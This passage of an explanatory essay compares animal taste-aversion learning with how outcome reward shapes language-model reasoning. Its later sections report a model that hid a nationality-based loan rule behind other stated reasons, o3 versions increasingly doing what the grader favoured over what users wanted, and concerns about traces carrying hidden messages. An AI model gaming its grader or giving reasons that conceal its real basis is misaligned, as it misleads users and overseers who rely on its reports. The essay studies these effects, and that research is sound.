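Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015), in *A molecular mechanism underlying gustatory memory trace for an association*, measured how far the delay can stretch. They gave rats saccharin for the first time and injected lithium chloride between 1 and 20 hours later. Rats learned the aversion with gaps of up to 8 hours but not with a gap of 20. The decline wasn't smooth. Gaps of one to three hours produced strong aversions that took until the seventh test to disappear, while aversions from gaps of four to eight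 hours had gone by the fourth. With a weaker dose, the rats learned over four hours but not five. When the illness came before the taste, they learned nothing. (The limit depends on the flavour, the animal and the poison, and Eelen cites an experiment that reached 24 hours.)

Part of the early, stronger period seems to depend on CaMKII, an enzyme also involved in the hippocampal learning described in the previous section. After rats tried a new taste, the level of an active form of CaMKII stayed raised for up to three hours in their insular cortex, which processes taste. Blocking the enzyme 25 minutes after the taste weakened learning over gaps of three and five hours. Adaikkan and Rosenblum conclude that it maintains the early trace. But blocking it two hours after the taste had no effect in rats that fell ill at three hours. The enzyme may therefore help set up the trace without maintaining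 it until the illness.

### How sickness brings a flavour back

Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, identified a way the brain can connect a food with later illness without sustained neural activity in between. Mice drank sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which was new to some and familiar to others that had drunk it on four earlier days. An injection of lithium chloride 30 minutes later made them ill. Two days after that, the mice could choose between the drink and water. Those for which the flavour had been new avoided it, but those already familiar with it still preferred it to water.

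A survey of activity across the whole brain pointed to the amygdala, where the new flavour had a stronger effect than the familiar one during drinking, during illness and at the later test. Zimmerman and colleagues then recorded individual cells in one part of it, the central amygdala, and found this sequence:

1. A new flavour activates 34% of the cells. A familiar flavour activates 17%, and water 11%.
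2. The activity fades once the mouse stops drinking.
3. Half an hour later, illness activates a group of brainstem cells, known as CGRP neurons, that connect directly to the central amygdala.
4. Their signal reactivates the cells that had responded to the new flavour, and has little effect on those that had responded to water.
5. When the mouse tastes the flavour again days later, the cells that the illness signal had reactivated most strongly respond more than before.

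The fading in step 2 rules out the simplest explanation, that the flavour cells keep firing until the illness arrives. The surroundings did not remind the mice of the drink either, because the researchers had moved the mice to a different box before the illness.

Several experiments support the role of the CGRP neurons. Stimulating them with light 30 minutes after mice tried a new drink made the mice avoid it, even without any poison. In mice that lacked these neurons, illness no longer preferentially activated the flavour cells, and learning was impaired. Silencing only the neurons' connections to the central amygdala during the illness weakened learning but didn't abolish it, so other routes must contribute.

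The evidence that reactivation causes the aversion is weaker. Cells changed more when the illness signal reactivated them more strongly, but this is a correlation, and nobody has yet blocked reactivation in just these cells to see whether the aversion disappears. The Transmitter's *‘It must be something I ate’ is hard-wired into the brain* reported that the team was working on the causal question and that the circuit may differ in primates.

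Researchers also don't know what marks the right cells during the silent half hour. Timothy Behrens, a neuroscientist at Oxford, told The Transmitter that some other signal must make the connection. Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that the signal is chemical. New flavours, but not familiar ones, strongly raised the activity of an enzyme called PKA in the central amygdala. The rise lasted only tens of seconds, but PKA can switch on a protein, CREB, that makes neurons easier to excite, presumably for much longer. The flavour cells would then respond more readily than their neighbours to any later signal. This would be an eligibility trace on whole cells, but the researchers tested only the first step, the rise in PKA.

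It is also not known how precise the mark is, because the mice had only one new flavour to blame. If a mouse had tried two new foods, the illness might have reactivated the cells for both. The recordings also covered a delay of only 30 minutes, whereas rats can link a food to an illness eight hours later.

### Why is such a long delay possible?

Kalat and Rozin (1973), in *"Learned Safety" as a Mechanism in Long-Delay Taste-Aversion Learning in Rats*, cite several studies showing that rats don't need an aftertaste to learn. This is evidence against the idea that the taste is still present when the illness begins, because it lingers in the mouth or comes back up from the stomach. Four other explanations make different predictions.

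| Explanation | What limits the delay | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved prior | The way evolution shaped this kind of learning | Long delays work for taste and illness, but not for a light and illness |
| Little interference | Other tastes during the delay | Without other tastes, the length of the delay shouldn't matter |
| Learned safety | The rat's growing belief that the food is safe | An extra, earlier taste of the food should weaken the aversion |
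| Relative intervals | The delay compared with the time the rat has gone without illness | Twice as long without illness should allow twice the delay |

The evidence for an evolved prior is the crossed result and the direct connection from the CGRP neurons to the amygdala. Such a prior would be useful because digestion takes minutes to hours and food is a likely cause of nausea. Eelen describes an experiment that seems to contradict it. Rats first learned that a black cage went with nausea. When the experimenters then added saccharin, the rats didn't blame the saccharin. Eelen doubts that an arbitrary cage could so easily displace a link that evolution had prepared. The result rules out a prior that overrides everything else, but a rat could still start out suspecting tastes and stop once it has a good explanation.

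In the interference account, proposed by the psychologist Samuel Revusky, a rat links an outcome to the most recent event of a suitable kind. In most experiments, dozens of suitable sights and sounds occur during even a short delay. Only tastes are suitable for illness, and a rat may go hours without a new one. As this account predicts, other tastes during the delay weaken the aversion. The account also suggests that rats could learn other tasks over long delays if no other suitable events intervened. In an experiment by the psychologist Bow Tong Lett, rats chose an arm of a T-maze, left the maze at once, and returned an hour later to its starting stem, where they got food if they had chosen correctly. They learned the correct turn. But Kalat and Rozin point out that aversions weaken as the delay grows even when the rat tastes nothing else, and that three strong new flavours during the delay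 interfered surprisingly little.

Kalat and Rozin's own explanation is that the rat slowly learns that the food is safe. They tested it by giving some rats a new solution 30 minutes before poisoning, and others the same solution both four hours and 30 minutes before. If a fading trace sets the limit, the second drink should renew it, and the rats that drank twice should learn at least as much as those that drank once. They learned less, about as little as rats that drank only once, four hours before poisoning. A similar comparison gave the same result for all three solutions tested. Rats also learned less about a solution they had drunk once three weeks earlier, so they still remembered it.

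These experiments rule out a trace that any drink would renew, but they are consistent with one that only a new flavour can start. PKA activity in mice rose after new flavours and hardly at all after familiar ones. If one drink makes a flavour familiar enough, the second drink in Kalat and Rozin's experiment would not have started a new trace. Learned safety could then work by preventing a flavour that has already proved harmless from starting another trace.

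In *Reconceptualized Associative Learning*, Gallistel (2025) denies that there are any eligibility traces or fixed windows for learning. On this view, animals record when events happened and look back through that record, as in the retrospective theories of dopamine. Learning depends on a ratio, which for a first illness is roughly the animal's time without nausea divided by the time from the taste to the nausea. For a rat with 60 days free of nausea, an illness eight hours after a new taste gives a ratio of 180. Gallistel argues that large ratios also allow learning from a single trial in other tasks. When rats pressed a lever once and food came 16 minutes later, most of them pressed more from then on than partners that had received food at the same times regardless of what they did.

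Gallistel's account explains why a delay of hours need not be long for a rat, but it is hard to reconcile with two of the findings above. The taste and the light in Garcia and Koelling's experiment had exactly the same timing, so no ratio of intervals can explain why the rats blamed only one of them. The same 60-day rat would also have a ratio of 72 with a gap of 20 hours, well above the 6 to 32 in the lever experiment, yet the rats in Adaikkan and Rosenblum's experiment learned nothing at 20 hours. Gallistel allows the ratio needed for one-trial learning to vary between species and procedures, which could rescue the theory but makes it harder to test. Austen and Sanderson (2019) studied a different task, in which mice learned when to expect food, and found that the delay mattered but the rate of reward didn't. This also counts against a purely relative account.

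None of the four explanations is enough by itself. Only an evolved prior explains the crossed result, while learned safety best explains why the aversion weakens even when nothing else happens between the food and the illness. Interference plays a smaller part.

### A short list of suspects

A learner can use a single outcome signal to link an outcome to a much earlier event if few events could be responsible and the learner can recall them. In six hours, a rat might notice 500 sights, sounds and movements but eat only two foods. If it blamed them all equally for an illness, each would get 0.2% of the blame. If it suspects only the foods, and considers a new food nine times as likely as a familiar one to be poisonous, the new food gets 90%. The order of the foods hardly matters. In experiments that Kalat and Rozin cite, rats that drank both a new and a familiar solution before being poisoned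 developed a much stronger aversion to the new one, even when they drank the familiar one later.

Recalling the earlier event matters as much as narrowing the list of possible causes. In the mice, the illness signal reactivated the flavour cells. Lett's rats had no such internal reminder, but Lett fed them in the maze where they had made their choice, and Eelen suggests that long-delay learning in ordinary tasks depends on prompting the animal's memory in this way. Neither case requires the animal to make predictions at every moment of the delay. Kalat and Rozin even cite rats that learned over longer delays than usual when they were under anaesthesia in the meantime.

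A language model can easily recall its earlier steps, but uniform outcome credit doesn't narrow down which of them are likely to have caused the outcome. Some methods try to narrow them down by having a model reread the finished reasoning trace and pick out the faulty step.

### Confidently blaming the wrong food

If an animal considers only a short list of possible causes, the true cause may not be on it. In Garcia's radiation experiments, X-rays made the rats ill, but the rats avoided the harmless saccharin. *Impact of the Aversive Effects of Drugs on Their Use and Abuse* describes early studies of poisoned bait in which rats blamed the food rather than the poison in it. Rats that had survived one dose refused the same bait afterwards, but readily ate the same poison when the experimenter put it into a different food.

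People make the same mistake. The psychologist Martin Seligman fell ill one night after a dinner of filet mignon with béarnaise sauce. Even after he learned that flu was the cause, he went on disliking the sauce, though not the steak or the restaurant.

These errors can last because a single illness is enough to create them. Garcia reports that rats first tested a month after the illness showed no apparent loss of the aversion. Eating the food again without falling ill weakens the aversion, as it did over repeated tests in Adaikkan and Rosenblum's rats, but an animal with other things to eat may never try the food again. For a rat, wrongly giving up one safe food usually does less harm than eating a poison twice. The error does more harm if a familiar food has gone bad, because the rat tends to blame whatever new food it ate that day and go back to the one that made it ill.

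## Which reasoning behaviours does outcome reward make more common?

Rewarding a language model for correct final answers makes habits more common if they appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. Unlike the sick rat, the model has no short list of possible causes to credit.

The best-documented large case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek took V3-Base, a model trained only to predict text, and used GRPO to train it on problems with checkable answers, without first showing it worked examples of long reasoning. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition, with one attempt per problem, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Over roughly 8,000 updates, the average answer also grew from a few hundred tokens to around 10,000, although the reward did not depend on length. The longer answers contained more rechecking and fresh starts. In a later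 version of the report, the team counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after about 8,000 updates.

The first report emphasised an "aha moment", in which the model stopped partway through a derivation to reconsider it. Liu and colleagues, who had traced GRPO's length bias, sampled answers from V3-Base and found that it already corrected itself in this way occasionally, so training made an existing behaviour routine.

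### How a rare habit spreads

Suppose 5% of a model's answers include a check, and that answers with a check are correct 40% of the time, while the rest are correct 20% of the time. The simplest outcome-based training method discards the wrong answers and trains the model to reproduce the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it keeps 20 of the 50 with a check and 190 of the 950 without one, so 9.5% of the answers it keeps include a check. If the model learns to match that set exactly, the share of its answers that include a check nearly doubles in one round.

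Each further round doubles the ratio of checked to unchecked answers, which began at 1 to 19.

| Rounds | Answers with a check | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 21.0% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 21.9% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 23.5% |
| 4 | 45.7% | 29.1% |
| 6 | 77.1% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 39.6% |

A real update is much smaller. If a single adjustable score decided whether the model checks, and the trainer used the plain policy gradient with a learning rate of 1, the first update would on average raise the share of answers with a check from 5% to 5.05%. The share would take about 58 updates to reach 10%, then only 66 more to reach 50%. Progress is slow at first because the behaviour is rare. At a 5% share, 34% of groups of eight answers would contain a check. For a behaviour found in one answer in a thousand, the figure is under 1%, and a behaviour that never appears can't become more common this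 way.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the general rule, which turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is an answer's score for some trait (1 if it includes a check, 0 if not), T is the average score, and ω is the factor by which an update changes the probability of that answer. In the first round above, ω is 1/0.21, or 4.76, for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, which averages 1.90 over the answers with a check. The covariance is 0.05 × 1.90 − 0.05 = 0.045, which is the rise from 5% to 9.5%. (A second term matters only when the trait is something inside the model, such as a pattern of activity, so that its score for the same answer can change during training.)

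Soubki and colleagues tested the rule by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on arithmetic. They measured how readily it adopted a user's wrong suggestion, a trait that wasn't part of the reward, and the rule closely tracked the change. The rule doesn't distinguish behaviours that cause success from those that merely accompany it, so a phrase that good solutions happen to contain can spread in the same way as a check that catches errors, even if the phrase doesn't help.

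### Why answers get longer

Checking makes an answer longer, as do most other ways of working carefully. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, studied how reinforcement learning affects length in a task simple enough to analyse completely. The model has to give the product of a row of values, each +1 or −1. Some training examples are long and show the running product after every value, while the others are short and contain only the result.

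A small transformer learned the long examples quickly and the short ones hardly at all, because learning to compute the product of 50 values in a single step takes an enormous number of examples. When 25% of the examples in its training text were long, it wrote long answers a quarter of the time and got them right. Half of its short answers were right, so it was correct 62.5% of the time overall (25% + 37.5%). But when it always chose the most probable next token, it gave only short answers and did no better than chance, even after nearly 13 million training examples.

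This changes when the share of long examples, p, passes one third. After writing one value, the model can stop, as in a short answer, or continue, as in a long one. The model can't tell which result a short answer should give, so only half of the short answers' probability, (1 − p)/2, goes with the value it has just written. Continuing is therefore more probable than stopping if p > (1 − p)/2, which means p > 1/3.

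Long answers succeed twice as often as short ones, the same ratio as in the table above. If 25% of answers are long at the start, one round of keeping only the correct answers raises that share to 40%, past the threshold. If only 5% are long, passing the threshold takes four rounds. In the experiments, a handful of GRPO updates took the model from chance to 100%, and its typical answer grew from one value to 50. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a version of this for a simpler kind of model. They also saw the pattern in multiplication and in 8-billion-parameter Llama models trained on a mixture of short and long solutions to mathematics problems.

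So answers can grow longer simply because longer answers are right more often, even if the reward doesn't credit individual steps or favour length. This growth doesn't prove that the model is reasoning well. When Tsilivis and colleagues started reinforcement learning before the model had learned enough from the long examples, answers could lengthen without the model ever mastering the task. The result also assumes that the training text already contains correct long solutions, so it explains how they become more common but not how they first arise.

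Outcome reward doesn't always make answers longer. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) uses a measurement of the model before any reinforcement learning to predict whether answers will at first get longer or shorter. The measurement combines how closely length tracks reward among answers to the same problem with how easily the parameters can change length. The prediction was correct in all three settings tested. Changing the prompt and the limit on answer length could reverse the trend.

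### The habits a model starts with

In the game of Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two models of about the same size on this game, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both began at a similarly low level. After 250 updates each, Qwen scored about 60% and Llama about 30%.

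A separate language model counted four behaviours in the models' answers: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed more of all four before training, and its scores rose as checking and backtracking became more common. Late in training it stopped writing remarks such as "which is too high" but kept searching, trying one combination after another until one worked.

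To test whether the starting habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues trained the models on example solutions that showed chosen behaviours, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama caught up with Qwen when the examples showed backtracking, but stayed at 30–35% when they contained empty reasoning or filler of the same length as the real examples, so extra tokens alone didn't help.

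Llama did just as well when every example solution was wrong, as long as the solutions showed the right behaviours. A failed attempt at Countdown can contain a dozen correct sums and backtrack sensibly several times, with only the final answer wrong. The model can learn how to search from such an attempt, and the outcome reward then reinforces the searches that succeed.

In models first trained on examples of all four behaviours, outcome reward made checking and backtracking more common, and setting subgoals and working backwards less common. But subgoals and working backwards each persisted when the examples paired them only with backtracking. Countdown has few enough combinations that trying and discarding them works well. A task with a longer chain of dependent steps might favour subgoals instead.

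Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, varied the amount of backtracking. They wrote solutions in which a solver took a set number of wrong branches and returned from each one, trained models on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Arc-1D is a puzzle about transforming a row of cells. These are the final scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Wrong branches per example | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
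|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| 3 (Sudoku: 10) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

Models needed more backtracking on harder puzzles, and on Countdown they did worse with three wrong branches than with none. The exact best number of wrong branches is doubtful, because a smaller Qwen model scored 28.9% on Sudoku with five but 0% with one or ten. The zeros look more like collapsed training runs than a real effect of the number.

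Without any example solutions, reinforcement learning mostly produced straight-line answers with no backtracking. On Countdown, the model sometimes backtracked, but it tended to redo the whole calculation instead of finding the error. On Sudoku, the reward stayed at 0.1, which was the credit for putting the answer in the right format. The starting model couldn't solve any of the test puzzles, so reinforcement learning had no successes to select from.

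### Rewards unrelated to the answer

If outcome reward mainly brings out existing habits, a poor reward might sometimes bring them out too. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that had already seen a great deal of mathematics. They measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of competition problems:

| Reward during training | Gain in percentage points |
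|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that match a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Unusually, this model often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it, and it performs better when it writes code. It did so in about 65% of answers before training and in more than 90% after, even with spurious rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo families, which lacked such a useful behaviour, gained little from those rewards or got worse.

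A reward decided by a coin flip doesn't covary with anything the model does, so under the selection rule it should have no effect on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which restricts rare tokens more than common ones, so even random rewards tend to strengthen what the model already does. When they removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

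MATH-500 is also a suspect test, because the same model had probably seen its problems in training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model the first 60% of each problem's text, and it completed more than half of the problems word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. Some of the gain from spurious rewards may therefore have been better recall of known solutions. The experiments show that a higher score for one Qwen model is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, but they don't show that correctness is unimportant.

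### A fifth of the tokens

Behaviours such as backtracking begin at particular words. At most points in an answer, the model assigns nearly all its probability to one next token, because it is finishing a word or copying a number. At a few points it could continue in several ways, often with a word such as "however", "suppose" or "wait". Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, is high at these points and close to zero almost everywhere else.

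*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied the outcome reward only to the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. For Qwen3-32B, this beat training on all tokens by 7.7 points on AIME 2024 and 11.0 on AIME 2025. The advantage was about five points for a 14-billion-parameter model, and an 8-billion-parameter model did about equally well either way. Training on only the other 80% made results much worse.

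Part of the reason is that an update barely affects tokens the model already gave a probability near 1, so even training on every token mostly changes the high-entropy ones. Leaving out the near-certain tokens also removes some noise. But entropy doesn't measure importance. It can be high when the model is choosing between "so" and "thus", which makes no difference, and low when the model writes a wrong formula that ruins the answer.

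### Amplifying old habits or building new ones

Gandhi and colleagues hold that reinforcement learning can amplify only behaviours that already appear in successful attempts. The main evidence for this view came from Yue and colleagues in 2025, who gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained on outcomes solved more problems than the base models with one attempt, but the base models usually solved more with hundreds of attempts.

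For example, suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With 256 attempts per problem, it would solve 92% of them. A trained model that always solves 90% of the problems and never solves the rest would still solve only 90%. The trained model is far more useful, but by this measure its range has shrunk. However, the measure overstates the base model's ability when answers are easy to guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a few hundred attempts can include a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

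Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From P(y|x) to P(y)*, accept that the base model sets the limit and try to bring out more of what it contains. They first trained only by penalizing wrong answers, leaving the question out when computing each update. After 20 updates, Qwen3-4B wrote 6.5 times as many reflections as before and changed direction 14.9 times as often. It had no correct answers to imitate, but making the tokens of failed answers less likely necessarily makes other tokens more likely, and here these included tokens used to reflect and change direction. The answers eventually became so long that they hindered further training, so Tan and colleagues switched to ordinary reinforcement learning partway through. The combination averaged 57.5% on six mathematics benchmarks, against 55.8% for GRPO, and also stayed ahead when the models had many attempts.

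However, outcome reward may also produce new reasoning. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) found that reasoning traces sometimes drift into odd or seemingly nonsensical language during training, specifically on new reasoning tasks where nobody can elicit the required behaviour from the base model. If outcome reward only made existing reasoning more frequent, the wording should stay close to what the base model would write. The drift suggests that on such tasks the model learns behaviour that its original training text didn't cover.

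The two sides disagree partly because one is talking about single steps and the other about whole solutions. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model takes each one with a probability of 0.1. It would produce the whole solution once in ten billion attempts, so by any practical test it can't solve the problem. If training on easier problems raises each probability to 0.9, the model produces the whole solution 35% of the time. Training has only made existing steps more common, but the model can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before. The sudoku runs show that this route fails when there are no easier successes to build on, because outcome reward then has nothing to reinforce.

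Most of the evidence for pure amplification also comes from small models and short training. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, calculates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 took about 5% as many processor hours as pre-training. For Beam, a model of similar size that Reflection AI trained in 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many as pre-training. Results from short runs like DeepSeek-R1's are therefore weak evidence about what longer runs like Beam's can produce. Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning is also getting harder, because developers now mix reasoning traces into the earlier stages of training. Lambert considers it unclear whether a true base model, with little ability to reason in writing, still exists.

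There is a strong case that outcome reward mostly amplifies behaviours that small models already have. That doesn't establish the broader claim that outcome reward can never build anything new, and the argument about combined steps is a reason to doubt that claim.

### Habits that pay on every task

Lambert estimates that current training uses around a million different environments, each with its own tasks and scoring. Habits that work in all of them are therefore rewarded more often than a trick that works in only one.

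Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of a helpful habit by 1.1, and the computing budget allows 40 rounds. If all 40 use the same task, the odds of a trick that works only on that task and the odds of a general habit both rise by a factor of about 45. If the trainer spreads the rounds evenly over 20 tasks, each task's trick is rewarded in only two rounds and its odds rise by a factor of 1.21, while the general habit is rewarded in all 40 and its odds still rise by a factor of about 45.

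Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a method for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several training set-ups and models. The method predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments. These could include careful checking, but also reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader will score highly and producing that, whether or not it is what the user wanted.

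In the toy model described in the post *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before reward-seeking dominates. The boundary where it starts to dominate is close to a straight line when the starting rate and the variety of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales. A low starting rate therefore delays the spread of reward-seeking but doesn't rule it out.

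Evidence from real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of o3 from different stages of one training run that their grader favoured one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader favoured. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. The two models differ in many ways besides the variety of tasks they were trained on. A direct test of the prediction would train some copies of one model on a few kinds of task and others on many, for the same length of time, and then compare how often they do what the grader favours.

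## Does outcome reward also reinforce steps that did not help?

Outcome reward often reinforces steps that did not help, because every token in a correct response gets the same credit. Averaged over many responses, the credit a step receives reflects its effect on success, so training should eventually discourage steps that lower the chance of success, but it does not discourage steps that make no difference. A correct response may contain a wrong step, text that the answer doesn't depend on, or a routine that helped earlier in training but no longer does. A careful reader can spot a wrong step, but finding out whether a piece of text affects the answer takes an experiment, and finding out whether it once did requires testing earlier versions of the model.

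### Right answer, wrong step

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on school-level problems. In one, the model wrote many solutions, and the trainers kept those with the right final answer and trained the model to reproduce them. In the other, the model learned to imitate solutions written by people. Human annotators then checked every step in 200 correct answers from each model.

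| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |

In one problem, the outcome-trained model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled the figure to 12. Because 12 is the right answer, the nonsensical sentence got full credit.

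The step-error figures are rough because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if an error counts only when both annotators mark it, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. The two models were also trained from different starting points. When Uesato and colleagues applied outcome training to the model that had imitated people, its step errors went from 11.4% to 12.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Outcome training seems mostly to have left existing errors in place rather than created new ones. Mathematics is also a favourable case for outcome training, since a wrong step usually ruins the answer.

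Final answers contain more information about the steps than this training used. The same team trained a second model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right, and used its scores to choose which solutions to train on. The rate of step errors in solutions with correct answers fell from 12.4% to 5.5%, without anyone labelling the steps.

A model that has memorised an answer can give it after any reasoning, good or bad. *CWM* (2025), a report on a coding model from Meta, describes removing mathematics problems that the model solved without reasoning in all 32 attempts, partly to avoid rewarding bad reasoning that came before a memorised answer.

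### Text that the answer does not depend on

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured whether models use what they write. They cut a reasoning trace off after its first k tokens, made the model answer at once, and recorded the probability pₖ of the answer it had given after the full trace of T tokens. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

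CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. If the model is 90% sure of its answer from the first token to the last, CIR is 0. If the probability is 10% for the first half of the trace and 90% for the second, CIR is about 0.18 (with natural logarithms).

Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace makes sense by itself. They deleted the answer from the trace and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. A trace scores 1 if GPT-4o mini gives the same answer both times, and 0 otherwise.

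Yu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B on 40 kinds of puzzle, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, while SR fell on 17. On matrix puzzles, accuracy could improve while the trace shrank to a vague plan. Two Qwen models of other sizes and a Llama model also had low scores on many tasks. On one number puzzle, the Llama model's entire trace became "reasoning process here", copied from the template in its instructions.

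A low CIR doesn't prove that the model ignored its trace. A model that finds the answer in the first tenth of a trace and spends the rest checking would score only about 0.04 if its confidence jumped from 10% to 90%. But the researchers also trained models to answer directly. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, these models did as well on average as those that wrote out reasoning, or slightly better, so the written reasoning on those tasks was mostly useless. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an advantage of 18 percentage points.

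When a task requires written reasoning, outcome reward can improve that reasoning. On the hardest level of a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. These were small models with short traces, so the results are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs in a large model on a long task.

As a remedy, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on a few clear traces from a stronger model, then applied outcome reward. They tried this on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. These are approximate scores at the end of training:

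| Example traces | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached 50–63% with the larger sets of examples. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures, with little change in accuracy. A model could earn the CIR bonus simply by delaying its decision, because CIR measures dependence on the text, not whether the task requires it. However, SR also rose under the CIR bonus, which suggests that the traces gained content.

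### Reasoning left over from earlier in training

Suppose a model writes out a certain routine in half its answers. At first, it succeeds in 90% of answers with the routine and 50% of those without it. The routine has an advantage of +0.2 over the model's average success rate, so training makes it more common. The model also gets better at answering directly. Once it succeeds 90% of the time either way, the routine's advantage is zero, and training does not make it less common again. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares such text to a vestigial organ. The text remains because it was once associated with high reward, whether or not the model still uses it.

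In *Do models say what they learn?*, Andy Arditi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to decide on loan applications. They rewarded it for approving every Canadian and rejecting every American, but did not tell it this rule. The model learned the rule within about 150 updates and followed it in 99.5% of new cases. It never gave nationality as a reason. When a Canadian applicant's expenses exceeded their income by $1,090, the model called the gap a minor concern, but it treated the same gap as a serious risk for an otherwise identical American.

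In *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Arditi made the trained model give its recommendation immediately. The model followed the rule 73.6% of the time with the original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that didn't ask for reasoning. Guessing would score 50%, because half the applicants were Canadian, so answering directly kept only about half to two thirds of the gain over guessing. Arditi still takes the results as evidence that the reasoning is vestigial.

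Another test counts against the vestigial account. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 cases in which the trace didn't mention the applicant's nationality, switched the nationality, kept the old trace and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the trace even when the trace contradicted the rule. When the model could add to the trace before deciding, 75% stayed the same. The model could often decide without a trace, but it relied on the trace when there was one. The experiments also don't show that the reasoning was ever more necessary than it is now. Forcing immediate answers at several points during training would test that.

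The idea that training selects text because it correlates with reward has better support. Arditi and colleagues tried other hidden rules, based on attributes such as age and income. Openly using the relevant fact tended to become more common if it had correlated with correct answers before training, and rarer if it had correlated with wrong ones. This is what the covariance rule from the previous section predicts.

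### Would a length penalty remove it?

A commenter on the post objected that vestigial text would mostly disappear if training penalised length, and its author agreed that this was likely. A penalty gives useless tokens a negative advantage, but it may be very small. In *CWM*, the reward for a correct answer fell steadily from 1 at 8,000 tokens to −1 at 64,000. Within that range, an unnecessary sentence of 50 tokens lowered the reward by less than 0.002, compared with a difference of 2 between a right and a wrong answer. Answers under 8,000 tokens were not penalised, and the developers phased the penalty out over the first 10,000 updates. A penalty like this discourages pages of useless text far more than a useless phrase.

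The post advises against length penalties because they might teach a model to save tokens by reasoning in a form that people can't interpret. Another participant argued that long traces are riskier because more words leave more room for hidden messages.

Outcome reward can also discourage useless steps without a length penalty. *SpeechGym* (2026) trained a voice agent with rewards for completing tasks and using its tools successfully. The agent's success rate rose from 24% to 53%, the share of tasks in which it got stuck in a loop fell from 14% to 5%, and it used about 5% fewer tokens per task. An agent with a limited number of turns is less likely to finish if it wastes them. In *Thyme* (2025), a model that answers questions about images soon stopped writing code it didn't need, although its training also rewarded reasoning consistent with the answer.

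### How useless text survives

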